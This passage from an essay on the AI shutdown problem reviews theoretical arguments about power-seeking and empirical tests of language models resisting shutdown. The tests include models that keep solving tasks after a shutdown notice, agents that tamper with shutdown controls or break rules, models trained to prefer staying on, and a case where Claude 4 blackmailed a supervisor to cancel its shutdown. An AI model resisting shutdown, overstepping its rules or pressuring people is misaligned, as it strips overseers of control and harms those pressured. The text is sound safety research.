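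For example, let γ be 0.9, and let the recurrent state be a room that the agent can enter at the next step and stay in. The discounted number of visits to the room is then 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. If shutdown is worth 12 and each visit is worth 1, the agent shuts down, because the room is worth only 10 in total. After the swap, shutdown is worth 1 and the room is worth 12 × 10 = 120, so the agent enters the room instead.

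The swap works whenever the discounted number of visits, V, is greater than 1. If shutdown is optimal, its reward is at least V times the room's, and therefore larger. After the swap, the agent can collect the larger reward V times by staying on, or the smaller one once by shutting down. V is lower when the agent discounts later rewards more heavily. For a room that the agent first reaches at the third step and can revisit every five steps, V is 1.98 if the discount factor γ is 0.9, but only 0.26 if γ is 0.5.

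If there are *n* suitable recurrent states, at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the training-compatible goals favour avoiding shutdown, by the same count as in the Pac-Man example. With nine such states, that is at least 90%.

The assumptions Krakovna and Kramar list include high γ, no negative rewards and no way back to familiar states. The swap also requires that no action available in training leads to the new states, a condition they don't list. Otherwise, a goal that values the room at 120 might imply that the agent should have gone there during training. Since it didn't, that goal would not be training-compatible.

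### Objections to the counts

The most important assumption is that training picks at random among the compatible goals. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad challenges this with the example of someone who comes across an unattended albino snake for the first time. People who have learned not to steal goats or garden snakes will leave this one alone too. But on the random-choice assumption, values that favour walking away are no more likely than the same values with walking away and stealing swapped. Every further misdeed available, such as using the snake to scare children, makes walking away less likely still. Thorstad argues that language models, like people, learn general features of situations, such as theft, and respond to them in new cases. They may well treat an unfamiliar shutdown request like the ones they know.

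That seems a good reason to reject equal likelihood, but the general feature a model learns may not be the one its designers had in mind. The CoinRun agent also carried over what it had learned, which was to run to the end of the level. Thorstad grants that models don't always do well in new situations, and welcomes Thornley's suggestion of including plenty of shutdown requests in training.

In his other paper, Thorstad objects to counting permutations at all, because an agent acts on the values it has. Suppose someone values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If the two numbers were swapped, this person would rob her, but that doesn't mean they could easily have turned out that way. Adding blackmail and murder to the options increases the number of permutations that favour crime without making this person any more likely to commit a crime. A count of permutations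 is informative only if training could easily have produced the permuted values, and the model in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* doesn't include training.

Thorstad also shows that a designer could easily reverse the counts by replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states in which each leads to all the others and none leads out. In every Dreamland state the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. Designers could then remove the danger by telling agents about Dreamland. If a sensible agent would instead treat all these states as equivalent, we can infer little about what it will do from the number of states.

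The second answer is more plausible, and it also affects the permutation counts for TurnTrout's environment. Correction to A was strictly optimal there for a quarter of the permutations when the reward depended on letter and colour. That share would rise to a half if the corrected agent could still choose to count one, two or three sheep, and each choice were a separate ending with its own reward.

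In *Instrumental divergence* (2025), the philosopher Dmitri Gallow asks what an agent with randomly chosen desires would do. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, reports that Gallow found biases towards keeping one's present desires and towards choices that leave more choices later. Gallow found no bias towards survival, and concluded that we shouldn't give better than even odds that such an agent will promote its own survival.

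Clark replies that the incentive doesn't depend on a random choice of desires, because an earlier shutdown makes any goal that takes time harder to achieve. But Clark concedes that without knowing the size of this effect, we have "an incentive, not a prediction". The reply also covers only agents that treat their goal as settled and have complete preferences, so it excludes Thornley's agents and those in the off-switch game. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) also defends a version of the claim that agents tend to seek power, but with a similar reservation: in many situations, no option counts as more powerful than the others, so the claim can't be used to predict what an agent will do. The claim is more useful where an agent could gain near-absolute power.

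### Models that finish their maths first

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, tested whether language models resist shutdown. Thirteen models answered maths questions, fetching each one with the same command. Partway through, a notice told them that the next use of the command would shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later questions. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

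An instruction to comply with shutdown reduced this to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs when told that shutdown should go ahead even if it interfered with the task, and in 2% when told that shutdown took priority over everything else. Thorstad takes most of the results for the other twelve models as evidence against widespread resistance, and points out that nothing harmful depended on the maths.

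A maximiser whose only goal was to solve the problems would behave like the models in the first version, since it would gain by continuing to run and get nothing for shutting down. But a model given two conflicting instructions, with no clear priority between them, might behave the same way. In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda tested this second explanation in a similar environment. They ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times on each version and counted anything other than immediate compliance as a failure, even looking at the files.

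| Instructions to the model | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| Solve the problems | 7% |
| Solve the problems, but allow a shutdown if one comes | 84% |
| The same, with shutdown taking priority over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, with a warning that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Solve the problems, then shut down after submitting the answers | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three versions. When Gemini failed to comply in the second version, its written reasoning always mentioned finishing the task or saving its work. In 89% of those cases, the reasoning also discussed whether the shutdown notice was part of the puzzle. Palisade's own clearer prompts worked less well, even in DeepMind's environment, so the exact wording matters. Rajamanoharan and Nanda don't claim that their wording would work elsewhere.

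One commenter on the post thought that "ambiguity" was the wrong diagnosis. In their view, the model had reasoned that a shutdown would stop it from finishing and had acted on that, as the theory predicts, and the clearer instructions merely outweighed this reasoning. Another participant distinguished avoiding shutdown to finish the current task from a general tendency towards self-preservation acquired in training, and saw no evidence of the latter in the experiment. The first commenter replied that the distinction hardly matters if a model reaches the same conclusion afresh for every task.

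The remedy depends on whether the goal comes from the prompt or from training. If it comes from the prompt, the prompt can also give shutting down a value, and one sentence may be enough to make shutdown the better option. (Hudson's test of a transformed goal also relied on a sentence in the prompt.) If the goal comes from training, the model may treat that sentence as an obstacle.

### Telling goals from confusion

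Keeping the rules clear while varying how much breaking them helps can separate the two explanations. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) did this with seven realistic office jobs in a computer terminal. Each job had an official procedure and a shortcut, which the rules usually prohibited. In two of the jobs, the shortcut was to tamper with shutdown controls. The agent had to preserve a training run that a cost limit was about to end in one, and submit some analyses before its virtual machine went offline in the other.

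The ten models took shortcuts in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these, taking shortcuts in 17% of their runs, compared with about 2% for the other eight models. The rate rose most, by 15.7 percentage points, when the official procedure was blocked and the agent had to break the rules or fail. The rules were as clear as before, so confusion about them doesn't explain the rise. Telling the models that success was critical had no comparable effect. This is good evidence that some models break clear rules to finish a task, but five of the seven jobs included in these figures had nothing to do with shutdown.

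Another method tests whether a model is attached to itself when it has no task to finish. *Existential Indifference* (2026) describes a test by Migliarini and colleagues in which a model decides whether to replace an existing AI system with a new one, once in the role of the existing system and once in the role of the candidate. If it exaggerates the costs of switching in the first role and dismisses the same costs in the second, the costs can't explain the difference.

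*Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) has a model choose between "keep" and "stop", and notes that even a consistent preference for staying on doesn't establish a motive. It also cites questionnaires from 2023 in which models expressed more desire to avoid shutdown after more training on human feedback.

*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes an attempt to train models to prefer staying on. The training examples argued that a shutdown would lose accumulated context and unfinished work. Another model then talked to the trained models in 36 scenarios about shutdown, replacement and similar topics, for up to eight turns each. The trained models also showed self-preserving behaviour in these longer conversations, although each training example was a single exchange. In one conversation that scored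 8 out of 10, the model clearly argued for its own continuation but did not refuse or deceive anyone. This fits TurnTrout's view of reward, since the models learned the behaviour by imitating examples, without being rewarded for staying on.

### Inserting a shutdown request into real work

A model may also ignore a shutdown request because it can't tell who sent it. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, including Thornley (2026), address this by letting the model check whether a request carries the trusted operator's digital signature. They cut off a recording of an agent at work partway through, insert one of six shutdown requests and see how a model responds. The requests include a plain "stop now", a production emergency and a warning that the budget has nearly run out. The model can stop, postpone, refuse or check the signature first.

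They tested seven models on 50 tasks from each of two programming benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and on 50 recordings of developers working with coding agents from the SWE-chat dataset. They tested six requests at each of ten points in every task and recording, for a total of 63,000 tests. The models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat.

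Biyani and colleagues also ran the benchmarks without a signature check. In another test, they planted false shutdown requests in files that the models read during Terminal-Bench tasks, to see whether the models would wrongly stop.

| Model | Failed to stop, SWE-bench | Failed to stop, Terminal-Bench | Failed to stop, SWE-chat | Failed to stop, Terminal-Bench without a check | Stopped for a planted request |
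|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9% | 11.7% | 6.1% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6% | 8.5% | 1.7% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3% | 3.9% | 1.8% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6% | 1.1% | 0% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0% | 0.4% | 0% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0% | 0.3% | 0% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.1% | 0% | 0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Without a check, Fable 5 ignored nearly a quarter of the genuine requests and obeyed a planted one only once, while Gemini stopped for almost every request, genuine or planted. With a check, both models complied nearly every time. Much of the apparent resistance in the fifth column is therefore probably doubt about who is asking.

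Some models carried on even after the check had confirmed the signature, in about 0.2% of all tests on SWE-bench, 0.4% on Terminal-Bench and 0.9% on SWE-chat. Doubt about the sender can't easily explain these cases, though other misunderstandings might. In 18.5% of the failures on SWE-chat, the model agreed to stop but chose the option to postpone. Other failures look more like a drive to finish the job. Kimi confirmed one scheduled shutdown and then postponed it because its fix was "complete and unsubmitted". In another test, it took the budget warning as a reason to hurry.

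The two causes also appear at different points in the recordings. DeepSeek's failure rate on SWE-bench rose from 1.6% near the start to 6.1% near the end, where more responses mentioned that the work was almost done. Qwen's rate on Terminal-Bench fell from 21.6% to 2.9%, mainly because it dismissed fewer requests as suspicious. A model's stated reason may not be its real one, but a single cause doesn't easily explain these opposite trends.

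Models may behave better when they recognise a test. Biyani and colleagues had two other models estimate the probability that each transcript came from an evaluation. The benchmark transcripts averaged 0.95 and 0.98. The SWE-chat transcripts averaged 0.79, about the same as transcripts of real use (0.81), so the SWE-chat results are probably the best guide to ordinary coding work.

### What the tests leave out

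Biyani and colleagues acknowledge that an agent would get a perfect score on ShutdownMod if it talked its operator out of ever requesting a shutdown. Other experiments give models a chance to prevent a shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* describes one by Anthropic in which Claude 4 could work out from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Claude 4 threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. In the tests by Cullen and colleagues, models could influence a human overseer, and even those with the new training often did.

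ShutdownMod also covers only goals that come from the prompt. Biyani and colleagues suggest repeating it with models deliberately trained to have bad goals, which might resist more. GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 did well, but both now have successors, and results vary too much between models and settings to assume that the successors will behave the same way.

None of these tests measures whether a model would try to get itself shut down. The planted requests come closest, but a model that stops for one may simply have mistaken it for a genuine request. Drawing on the coin toss that Soares and colleagues used, researchers could run a better test by giving agents a way to trigger their own shutdown and checking whether they use it more often when their task is going badly than when it is going well.
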